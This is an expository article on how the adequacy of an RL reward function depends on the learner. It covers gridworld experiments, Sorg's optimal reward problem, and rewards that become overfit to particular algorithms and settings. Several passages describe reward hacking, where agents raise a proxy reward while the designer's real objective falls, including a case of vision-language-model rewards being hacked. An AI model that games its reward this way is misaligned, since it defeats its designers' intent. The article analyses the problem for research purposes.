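# How the Adequacy of a Reward Depends on the Learner Trained on It

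## Three ways to judge a reward function

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program acts and receives a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that its later actions bring higher numbers. Engineers use RL to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. Designers write this rule or fit it to data, and it is easy to get wrong. The program may then achieve nothing, or it may collect a lot of reward while doing something its designer never intended.

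Designers usually judge a reward function by training a program on it and watching what happens. The outcome depends on the training procedure as well as the reward, so a bad result may come from a bad reward or from a procedure that made poor use of a good one. Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing three judgments that often go by the same name.

### Environment, reward, policy and learner

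*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a classroom tool in which an agent, the program that chooses the moves, navigates a grid of 5 by 5 cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner and moves one cell at a time. The goal is in the bottom-right corner. Two other cells are pits, and two are walls that block the way. An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or a pit. The grid and its rules of movement make up the environment, and the agent's current cell is the state.

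Under the tool's default settings, entering the goal gives a reward of +10 and entering a pit gives −10. Every other move gives −0.1, including a bump into a wall. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves. The first seven give −0.1 each and the last gives +10, so the return, which is the sum of the rewards, is 9.3.

Most RL methods discount the return: they multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favors quick success. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. The grid's default is γ = 0.95, which makes the eight-move route worth

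−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 10 × 0.95⁷ = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. The value of a policy is its average discounted return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and more than one policy can be optimal. On a grid this small, value iteration can find the optimal policies exactly. It computes each cell's value from its neighbors' values and repeats until the values stop changing.

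Value iteration needs the full rules of the environment, which designers rarely have for larger problems. An agent must then learn by trial and error. Jueng's tool uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every move it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Repeated updates spread the value of the goal backwards through the table, roughly one cell per visit. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but on a fraction ε (epsilon) of its moves, 0.3 by default, it picks at random. Without this exploration, it might never find anything better than its first discovery.

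"Learner" here means everything besides the reward and the environment that determines which policy training produces. It includes the algorithm, the table or neural network that stores the results, the initial policy, settings such as α, γ and ε, and the number of episodes. A single setting can determine the result. Jueng trained agents for 600 episodes on the same default rewards. Those with γ at 0.5 or 0.95 reached the best possible return of 9.3, while the final return with γ = 0 was −6.1. With γ = 0, an agent counts only the next reward, so it cannot carry the goal's +10 back to cells further away.

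### Fidelity, the optimum test and the behavioral verdict

The designer's objective, also called the true reward, is the measure by which the designer ultimately judges behavior. The agent trains on a reward r, which is called a proxy reward if it differs from the true reward.

One way to judge a reward function is by its fidelity, which is how closely r agrees with the designer's objective, either in its values or in how it ranks outcomes. Comparing raw values is too crude, because two rewards can look quite different and still favor the same behavior. For example, doubling every reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, because the discounted additions along any path cancel except at the two ends. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*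 (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC, which removes the shaping and then measures the correlation between what remains of the two rewards. The distance runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1.

A reward function can also be judged by how closely its ranking of outcomes matches a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) measures this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten therefore has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above leaving the car parked. Many people would prefer the parked car. With this policy counted as a fourth outcome, there are six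 pairs to compare. A person who disagrees with the reward only on that pair agrees on the other five, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The optimum test evaluates the policies that maximize r exactly, whether or not any real learner would find them. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) define it as the average score, on the true reward, of all policies that are optimal for the candidate reward. They do not use it because their tasks include insulin dosing over episodes of 5,760 steps, and finding an optimal policy for such a problem is intractable. They measure ranking agreement instead, and they distinguish this aim from producing "reward functions that can train policies".

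*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an exchange between a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice might define her task as a set of acceptable policies, which corresponds to the optimum test, or as an ordering over policies or whole courses of events, which corresponds to fidelity. An ordering carries more information. If the task is only "reach the goal as fast as possible", walking into a fire and standing still forever are both non-optimal, although Alice surely prefers one to the other.

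The behavioral verdict brings in the learner. Fix an environment, and let

A(r, L) = the expected score, on the designer's objective, of the policy that learner L acquires from reward r.

The expectation averages over randomness in both training and the environment. Since A(r, L) is a number, calling a reward "adequate" also requires a threshold. Gleave and colleagues trained agents to steer a point around a wall toward a target. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.19 on average, and agents trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons scored −5.57. Only the designer can decide whether that loss is tolerable.

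Although r determines the optimal policies, the learner still matters because r also affects how efficiently an agent learns. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, note that a reward both defines the task and provides the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently. They analyze the first role and leave learning dynamics for later, while the behavioral verdict covers both. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Devidze observes that countless rewards share the same optimal behavior but differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them, so Devidze's general procedure for designing a reward includes the learning algorithm as an input.

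### Fidelity against the optimum

A reward can be nearly right and have a disastrous optimum. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can pass through a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, to a terminal goal with a large reward M. It then returns to the common state for a long wait. Suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is M/20. With M = 100 and a wait of about a thousand steps, the round trip averages roughly 0.1 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives a proxy reward of 5 per step. The optimal policy for the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

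Gleave and colleagues prove a guarantee in the other direction. If r is at EPIC distance D from the true reward, the loss from following r's optimal policy is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K grows when the sample of transitions used for the comparison misses places the optimal policies visit. The bound is loose when γ is close to 1, and Marklund's example, which averages reward over an endless future, is the extreme case. The dependence on K also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except for a higher reward near a false goal far from the usual routes. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on the transitions of a randomly moving agent and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert movement, and agents trained on it scored −30.4.

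In the opposite case, a reward's values look wrong but its optimum is perfect. An action's optimal advantage is its value under optimal play minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Knox and colleagues show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that using this quantity as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. On Jueng's grid, such a reward should let the learner with γ = 0, which ended at −6.1, act optimally. It would not help an exact planner, which finds an optimal policy under either reward.

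### The gridworld with a rewarding pit

Jueng's tool lets students edit the rewards, and a favorite edit is to make the pits pleasant. Keep the default rewards as the designer's objective, and let the learner train on a proxy in which entering a pit pays R. Both pits lie four moves from the start. Three of those moves cost 0.1 and the fourth pays R, so the discounted value of going to a pit is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³R = −0.285 + 0.857R.

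The route to the goal is still worth 6.380. The pit is the better destination when −0.285 + 0.857R exceeds 6.380, or when R exceeds 7.774. Jueng found the same threshold numerically. The threshold depends on the discount factor, so the optimum test has no definite result without a stated discount. Without discounting, the pit is better only when R − 0.3 exceeds 9.3, or when R exceeds 9.6. A pit reward of 8 or 9 therefore passes the test at γ = 1 and fails it at γ = 0.95.

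At R = +5 the pit is worth about 4.0, well below 6.380, and every optimal policy leads to the goal. Q-learning with ε = 0.3 and 600 episodes nevertheless produced a policy that ends in a pit in all 10 seeds (independent repetitions with fresh random numbers). During training, 100% of episodes ended in a pit. The pits are nearer than the goal, so the agent reaches one first, records a positive value for it in the table, and returns to it. Because a pit ends the episode, the agent hardly ever reaches the goal, and the larger reward has little chance to enter the table. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state, so a long enough run with enough random movement should find the goal, but Jueng reports no such run at +5.

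At R = +20, the pit is worth 16.86, and the optimal policy goes straight into it. Q-learning found that policy in all 10 seeds.

The table compares the three judgments. Its ranking column gives discounted values under the edited reward. In that column, wandering forever without reaching anything has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.95) = −2. The last two columns give A(r, L) for two learners, scored by the undiscounted default rewards, under which falling into a pit by the shortest route scores −10.3.

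| Pit reward | Ranking of outcomes (fidelity) | Optimal policy ends in | A(r, L), exact planner | A(r, L), Q-learning, 600 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (default) | goal 6.38, wandering −2.00, pit −8.86 | goal | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| +5 | goal 6.38, pit 4.00, wandering −2.00 | goal | 9.3 | −10.3 |
| +20 | pit 16.86, goal 6.38, wandering −2.00 | pit | −10.3 | −10.3 |

The three judgments give different results for the +5 reward. Its fidelity is imperfect because it ranks the pit above harmless wandering. It passes the optimum test, and it passes the behavioral test with the planner but not with the Q-learner.

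The Q-learning agents end in a pit every time at both +5 and +20, so their behavior alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 result, a failure to explore, for reward hacking, which is behavior that raises the proxy reward while the designer's objective falls or stalls. More exploration should fix the agent at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent walk into the pit more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. Jueng could separate the two cases because value iteration supplied the optimal policy for comparison, which few real problems allow.

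### What a trained policy can reveal

The literature on learned rewards has the same ambiguity. Researchers usually judge a reward by what Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, which means training a policy on the reward and inspecting its behavior. They point out that this method can reject a sound reward because the algorithm failed to optimize it, or accept a faulty one because its faults happened not to show. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it heads for C, the worst of the three. The +5 reward has the same structure, with the pit as C.

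*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) also point out that when a trained policy misbehaves, it is often unclear whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault. Designers still judge rewards by training policies on them because they often have few alternatives. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) explains that people mostly learn a reward from human judgments when they cannot write down the true one, so they have nothing to compare the learned reward with. The paper adds that nobody knows how much the judgment of a reward depends on the choice of algorithm, network, computing budget and settings.

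An experiment by Gleave and colleagues suggests how large the effect can be. They learned two rewards for the point-steering task using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy called the generator. The generators scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained from scratch on the final rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The comparison is imperfect because the generators had trained on a succession of earlier versions of each reward. Still, it suggests that the rewards were accurate along the paths the generators took but unreliable in the states a new agent explores.

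A reward function can also fail in more than one way. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robots whose only reward is a video-language model's estimate of their progress, distinguishes reward hacking, where estimated success is high but true success is low, from what it calls signal-limited failure, where both are low because the reward is too flat or too noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by being hacked, while the paper's own specialized model more often failed by giving too weak a signal. These comparisons change the source of the reward, but the same two failures can arise when the reward r stays fixed and only the learner L changes, which is the claim at issue. A(r, L) can reach the pass mark with one learner and fall short with another, either because the second learner learns too little from r or because it is good enough at raising r to exploit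 its errors.

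## Why the best reward for a limited agent can differ from the designer's objective

The designer's objective can be a poor reward for a learner that cannot make full use of it, even though no other reward has higher fidelity and it passes the optimum test by definition. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program rewarded only for winning. This feedback is sparse, so a learning algorithm can do little with it. Also rewarding the capture of the opponent's queen might help the program win more games, even though the designer cares only about wins.

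### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of a reward as an optimization problem. In their version evolution plays the designer, and the objective is an animal's fitness, averaged over the environments it might be born into. Sorg restates the problem for a person who builds one agent for one environment. With the agent's parameters θ written out, the designer looks for

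r*(θ) = arg max over r in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(r, θ)⟩ ]

Here G(r, θ) is the agent formed by combining reward r with parameters θ that describe the learner. Placed in environment M, the agent produces a history h of observations and actions. U(h) scores that history on the designer's objective, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to search. The formula picks the reward that maximizes A(r, L) for a fixed learner L, except that U also counts what happens while the agent is learning.

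Because θ appears inside the expectation, changing the agent can change the best reward. For any agent, if 𝓡 includes the designer's objective, the best reward in 𝓡 scores at least as well as that objective.

Singh and colleagues show how the best reward for an agent can differ from the designer's objective. Their agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escapes. The objective, called fitness, is the number of meals eaten. The researchers simulated Q-learning agents with 54,000 different rewards. When food was available throughout, the best reward gave 0.7 or 0.3 for a meal, depending on the state of the boxes, and 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box while hungry. Opening a box does not itself increase fitness, but agents with this reward ate more over a lifetime of 10,000 steps than agents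 with the best reward given only for eating.

### Six types of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask when a designer gains from giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. They define six types of agent, which differ in their reward and in how freely the designer can choose everything else about them. "Feasible" settings are those the designer has the resources to search and run. The unbounded set contains every mapping from histories to actions, however much computation it would require.

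| Reward | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best feasible settings | Best settings without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | A | B | C |
| Reward tuned to the agent | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in this table only adds to the designer's options, so the score cannot fall. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E.

These orderings are true by definition and would hold even if all six agents were equally good. Sorg and colleagues make the stronger claim that in many environments E is strictly better than B. They cannot test it directly, because finding the best feasible settings is usually intractable. Their experiments instead compare A with an approximation of D, so they don't show how much of each gain a designer could have achieved by keeping the original reward and choosing better settings.

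### A planner that looks too few steps ahead

The first experiment uses a 3-by-3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and walls separate the corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's objective gives 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, averaged over an endless run. The agent observes its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry.

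The agent estimates the effects of its actions by counting what has followed each one, and it plans by looking d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′) ], with Q₀ = 0

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and T̂ is the estimated probability of reaching each one. The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

The longest trip from one worm to the next takes six moves. Eating is the seventh step, and the reward arrives on the eighth, so a planner of depth 8 can always find a worm within its horizon. A shallower planner sometimes finds none, in which case all its actions have the same value and it moves at random.

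To help the shallow planners, Sorg and colleagues add a reward for actions the agent has not taken recently:

r = β_E φ_E + β_c (1 − 1/c)

The feature φ_E is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The term 1 − 1/c is 0 for an action repeated immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.95 after twenty. Setting β_E = 1 and β_c = 0 recovers the designer's objective. With a positive β_c, an agent that has no worm within range moves toward places it has not visited recently, so it searches the corridors systematically.

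The researchers repeated the search for good weights at every planning depth from 0 to 9, scoring each candidate by the worms eaten in 10,000 steps. They then ran agents with the best weights and with the designer's objective for 200,000 steps each, and averaged the results over 200 trials. The tuned reward didn't help at depth 0, because an agent that doesn't plan makes no use of its reward. It also didn't help from depth 8 up, because the agent already behaved optimally when trained on the designer's objective. It helped a lot at the depths in between, where an agent with the tuned reward sometimes did at least as well as an agent with the designer's objective that planned two steps further ahead.

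The recency reward produces this gain by changing the agent's behavior permanently. The worm keeps moving, so the agent has to keep searching. Potential-based shaping would be a poor description of the gain, because shaping mainly speeds up learning, and faster learning does not raise an average over an endless run.

### A planner with the wrong model

In the second experiment, the agent can plan any number of steps ahead, but it observes the worm only when standing on it. It still builds its model as if each observation described the whole situation. The table gives the average score per step and the number of worms this implies over a 200,000-step run.

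| Agent | Score per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Trained on the designer's objective | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Trained on the tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 23,060 |

The agent trained on the true objective did far worse than random movement. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck checking the same location repeatedly, because its model predicts some chance of a worm there and it doesn't remember that it just found the place empty. A new worm never appears where the agent ate the last one, so an agent that stays put after a meal will not eat again. The unbounded agent, by contrast, keeps track of the places it has checked since its last meal.

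The tuned reward put a weight of 0.989 on recency and only 0.147 on eating. The recency weight had to be much larger because the recency term must outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. With this reward, the agent reached about 65% of the unbounded agent's score, even though its model still could not predict where the worm was.

A designer who judged rewards by this agent's behavior would reject the designer's objective itself.

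Two further environments test whether a reward tuned in one environment also works in another. In the first, the shortest route passes through a dark room of two cells that the agent's location sensor cannot tell apart. When trained on the objective, the agent keeps entering and leaving on the same side, and scores 0.0138 per step. With a tuned reward that penalizes visits to places it models badly, the agent takes a longer route around the room and scores 0.0895. In the second environment, a fan blows the agent back from the direct route. There the agent scores 0.0335 when trained on the objective and 0.0806 with a reward tuned in that environment. Swapping the two tuned rewards changes the scores little, to 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0782 in the wind. Both environments used the same agent, so the result is evidence about transfer to new environments, not to new learners.

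### Agents without bounds

The first experiment suggests that tuned rewards become unnecessary once an agent is capable enough. Sorg and colleagues similarly conjecture that E and F perform equally well, because unbounded agents can maximize the designer's objective directly and need no other reward. Their reasoning doesn't match these labels, since E is bounded and the argument compares two unbounded agents, C and F.

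The second experiment is evidence against the literal reading of the conjecture, that a tuned reward makes up for every limitation. If the agent with the faulty model is the only feasible one, then E is the agent that scored 0.0745, at least with the rewards searched, while F scores 0.1153 or more.

Sorg's thesis reduces the six types to four and compares the correct pair, claiming that an unbounded agent does equally well with the designer's objective and with a tuned reward. This was previously a conjecture, but it now follows from the definition of the unbounded set, which contains every mapping from histories to actions. That includes the best mapping, which no reward can improve on.

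E can equal F for a different reason if the designer may use any reward. Sorg describes a reward of 0 for the action that a chosen policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. An agent that looks one step ahead will follow that policy exactly and, as with the optimal-advantage reward of Knox and colleagues, doesn't need to look further. But the designer must already know the policy, so the work of computing it has only moved from the agent to the design of the reward.

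The paper also predicts that tuned rewards will help less and less as the set of feasible agents grows. The gain from tuning, E − B, can never exceed F − B, the gap between the best feasible agent trained on the objective and the best agent of all. This limit falls as B improves, but the gain itself can still rise. In the first experiment, it rose from nothing at depth 0 to a peak at intermediate depths, then fell back to nothing at depth 8. A moderately capable agent may therefore have more to gain from a tuned reward than a very weak one.

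An agent also needs more than unlimited planning depth to count as unbounded. The agent that found about two worms in 200,000 steps had unlimited planning depth but was limited in another way. Sorg later ran a version of the experiment with a hidden worm and random slips in movement. Agents rewarded with the designer's objective did worse when they planned 2, 3 or 7 steps ahead than when they planned only one step ahead, because deeper planning gave a wrong model more influence over their behavior.

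### The same reward under a different bound

The conjecture compares the best reward for each agent. It does not cover keeping the reward fixed while changing the agent. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports an experiment that gives a reward tuned at one planning depth to an agent with a different depth. Three of their results come close to such a test, but they suggest different answers.

The clearest example involves the length of an agent's life. On another 6-by-6 grid, a Q-learning agent can eat worms, which the designer values at 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a second location and use it as bait to eat a fish, which the designer values at 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg tuned a separate reward for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored worms and strongly penalized fish, reversing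 the designer's ranking. The agent had time to learn fishing but too little left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored fish and penalized worms.

Sorg then compared how agents performed over time with the rewards tuned for 25,000 and 26,000 steps. The agent with the first reward soon settled into eating worms. The agent with the second started slowly, overtook it by step 26,000, and kept gaining at a higher rate. The reward that was best for the shorter run therefore held the agent back in a longer one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training budget, because a longer life also extends the period over which the designer scores the agent.

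The Acrobot task gives the opposite result. A two-part robot arm has to swing its tip above a line, and the designer wants it to take as few steps as possible over 50 attempts. Sorg and colleagues trained Q-learning agents that divided each dimension of the arm's position and speed into k bins. At every value of k they tested, the best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. Agents trained on this reward did better than agents trained on the designer's objective except at k = 2, where the bins were too coarse for the agent to use the information about height. A designer could apparently have tuned this reward at one value of k and used it at most of the others.

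In the third case, a planner that looked further ahead did worse on the same reward. Sorg gave planners in a maze with pits the true long-run value, under optimal play, of each state at the edge of their look-ahead. The thesis proves that this is equivalent to adding a potential-based shaping reward. The planners judged each action from only two sampled outcomes. Looking 3 steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 1 step ahead with the designer's objective alone, but worse once these values were added. The one-step planner had nearly perfect information, while the three-step planner accumulated sampling errors that the values at the edge could not correct.

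Whether a reward works for a different learner seems to depend on what it was compensating for. The height of the arm is useful information for almost any learner. The penalty on fish makes up for a shortage of time, and it does harm once the learner has enough time. The recency reward may also carry over poorly, because the agents in these experiments treat the recency bonuses as fixed while they plan. An agent that could foresee how the bonuses change might collect more reward from varying its actions than from eating worms. With the weights from the second experiment, a meal adds 0.147, while choosing an action last used twenty steps ago over one used two steps ago adds 0.989 × (0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.445. Later work swapped rewards directly between learning algorithms in a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty.

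### The cost of the search and the need for a known objective

Tuning a reward to an agent means running that agent many times, and each new agent needs a new search. The early experiments searched by brute force. The designer also has to choose which rewards to search, and the recency term came from an existing understanding of why shallow planners fail. Sorg later developed a method that adjusts the reward during a single lifetime, but the thesis still does not account for the total resources that reward design requires.

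In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) account for the computing time an agent spends searching for a better reward than the designer's objective. Weak mitigation requires only that such a reward exists, while strong mitigation requires that the agent do better by spending part of its computing time on finding one. On a foraging grid of 5 by 3 cells, the search was worthwhile when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, spending it all on deeper planning worked better, and at depth 11 the agent behaved optimally with the objective as its reward. In the board game Othello, the search nearly doubled the time per decision for some settings, but agents that searched still played better than conventional agents given equal time.

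The search also needs a way to score every candidate, and the framework assumes that the designer has one. Bratman and colleagues say that the designer's objective must be known from the start. Sorg makes the same assumption but gives an example of how it fails. Someone building a self-driving car might reward it for arriving and punish it for crashing, then discover that it drives on the shoulder because nothing in its goals forbids this. Solving the optimal reward problem would not reveal the omission if the scoring objective left out the shoulder too. Designers who learn a reward from human judgments usually have no U(h) to maximize.

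## How rewards become fitted to one algorithm and its settings

Most designers search for a reward less systematically than Sorg did. They write a reward, train an agent on it, edit the reward based on the result, and repeat. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward by trial and error. When performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. Designers judge each edit with whatever algorithm they are using at the time, so the finished reward may suit that algorithm better than others.

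### What it means for a reward to be overfit

Booth and colleagues define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment that has no reward yet. Adding a reward supplies everything needed to train a policy. Let M(τ) be the designer's score for a course of events τ, let D be a distribution of learning contexts, and let D₁ be one or more contexts drawn from it. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

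E[ M(τ) | r₁, D₁ ] > E[ M(τ) | r₂, D₁ ]

E[ M(τ) | r₁, D ] < E[ M(τ) | r₂, D ]

In words, training with r₁ produces better policies than training with r₂ in the contexts the designer tried, but worse ones across the whole range of contexts. This adapts the usual definition for prediction models, in which a model is overfit if another model fits the training data less well but does better on data in general. Here, learning contexts replace data.

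Whether a reward is overfit therefore depends on which contexts D includes. A reward might be overfit relative to a mixture of four algorithms but still be good for someone who will use only one of them. The definition also uses neither the size of the two differences nor the reward's optimal policy.

### The Hungry Thirsty grid

The experiments use a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The designer's objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

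A reward consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is only hungry, c when it is only thirsty, and d when it is neither. The designer's objective is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues allowed each number to take nine values from −1 to 1 and excluded rewards that obviously favor standing at the water and drinking. This left 5,196 rewards.

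The score counts the steps without hunger throughout training. It therefore measures both the speed of learning and the quality of the final policy, whereas A(r, L) measures only the quality of the final policy.

### Changing the discount factor or the learning rate

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on each of the 5,196 rewards ten times, for 2,000 episodes each time, at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. They then reran selected rewards 1,000 times. The table shows some of the rerun scores, converted to average steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The 90% intervals are about ±3.8 steps, and a dash marks a combination they did not rerun.

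| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49.0 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 49.6 | 40.8 | 5.0 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 6.3 | 47.1 | – |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 4.3 | – | 48.1 |

The second reward works well at γ = 0.99 and almost completely fails at 0.5, while the fourth does the reverse. The first two rows also nearly fit the definition. At γ = 0.99 the second reward scores 49.6 to the first's 49.0, a lead too small to be reliable, but averaged over γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 it scores 27.3 to the first's 49.7.

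The discount factor can change whether a reward is adequate by changing which policy is optimal, as it did on Jueng's grid, or by changing how well the agent learns when the optimal policy stays the same. A reward nine steps away keeps 91% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 0.2% at γ = 0.5. But an endless run of −1 rewards is worth −100 at γ = 0.99 and only −5 at γ = 0.8, so the estimates may take much longer to settle at the higher discount factor. This may be why [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did so badly at γ = 0.99. Booth and colleagues did not compute the optimal policy for each reward at each discount factor, so their results do not separate the two effects.

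The learning rate provides a cleaner test because it does not affect which policy is optimal, so a difference in performance between two rates must come from the learner. With the reward [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], agents went without hunger for about 39 steps per episode at a learning rate of 0.05 and about 14 at a rate of 0.25.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) measure how much the policy that a reward makes optimal depends on the discount factor, γ. They define a reward's subjective discount as the lowest value to which γ can fall, starting from the environment's own, before the target policy stops being optimal. In a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, they generated about 10 million random rewards and kept the 5,000 that made the target policy optimal. Q-learning agents trained on these differed greatly in how soon they preferred the right actions,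 and they usually learned faster from rewards with a low subjective discount. The relation was loose, and among rewards constructed to have a particular subjective discount, intermediate values worked best. Booth and colleagues point out that most of this work used a single Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings, so which rewards lead to the fastest learning may depend on the learner.

The dependence on settings also appears in larger tasks. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They varied one setting and one reward weight at a time over 100 values each, averaged ten runs at every point, and found that the two depended on each other to varying degrees. They then tuned settings and reward weights together in four environments. Joint tuning clearly improved on the baseline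 in two of them and was competitive with it in the other two, so the dependence does not always affect performance much in practice.

### Rankings across settings and algorithms

A reward that works for one learner but fails for another shows that overfitting can occur. To find out how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by score under one learner and again under another, then compared the rankings.

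They also compared four algorithms on a 6-by-6 grid. These were Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks, DDQN, A2C and PPO. DDQN estimates action values, as Q-learning does, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. Training a neural-network agent takes several minutes, so the researchers used only 107 rewards, which experts had written for a study described below. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and each score is the average of ten runs.

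The measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column shows the equivalent share of reward pairs that both learners rank in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
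| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Booth and colleagues conclude that a reward's rank under one learner is a poor predictor of its rank under another. If that were true in general, a judgment of a reward based on one learner's behavior would hardly apply to a new learner.

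The figures for the four algorithms are too imprecise to establish this. With 107 rewards, a rank correlation is uncertain by about 0.13 either way, so the −0.04 between PPO and DDQN is compatible with anything from −0.17 to 0.09. The p-value for that pair is 0.62. Booth and colleagues count low correlations as support for their hypothesis even where the p-values are high, but a high p-value means only that the data fail to rule out a correlation of zero, and is not evidence that the correlation is zero. The comparisons with 5,196 rewards are precise to within about 0.02, and all four correlations are positive but small.

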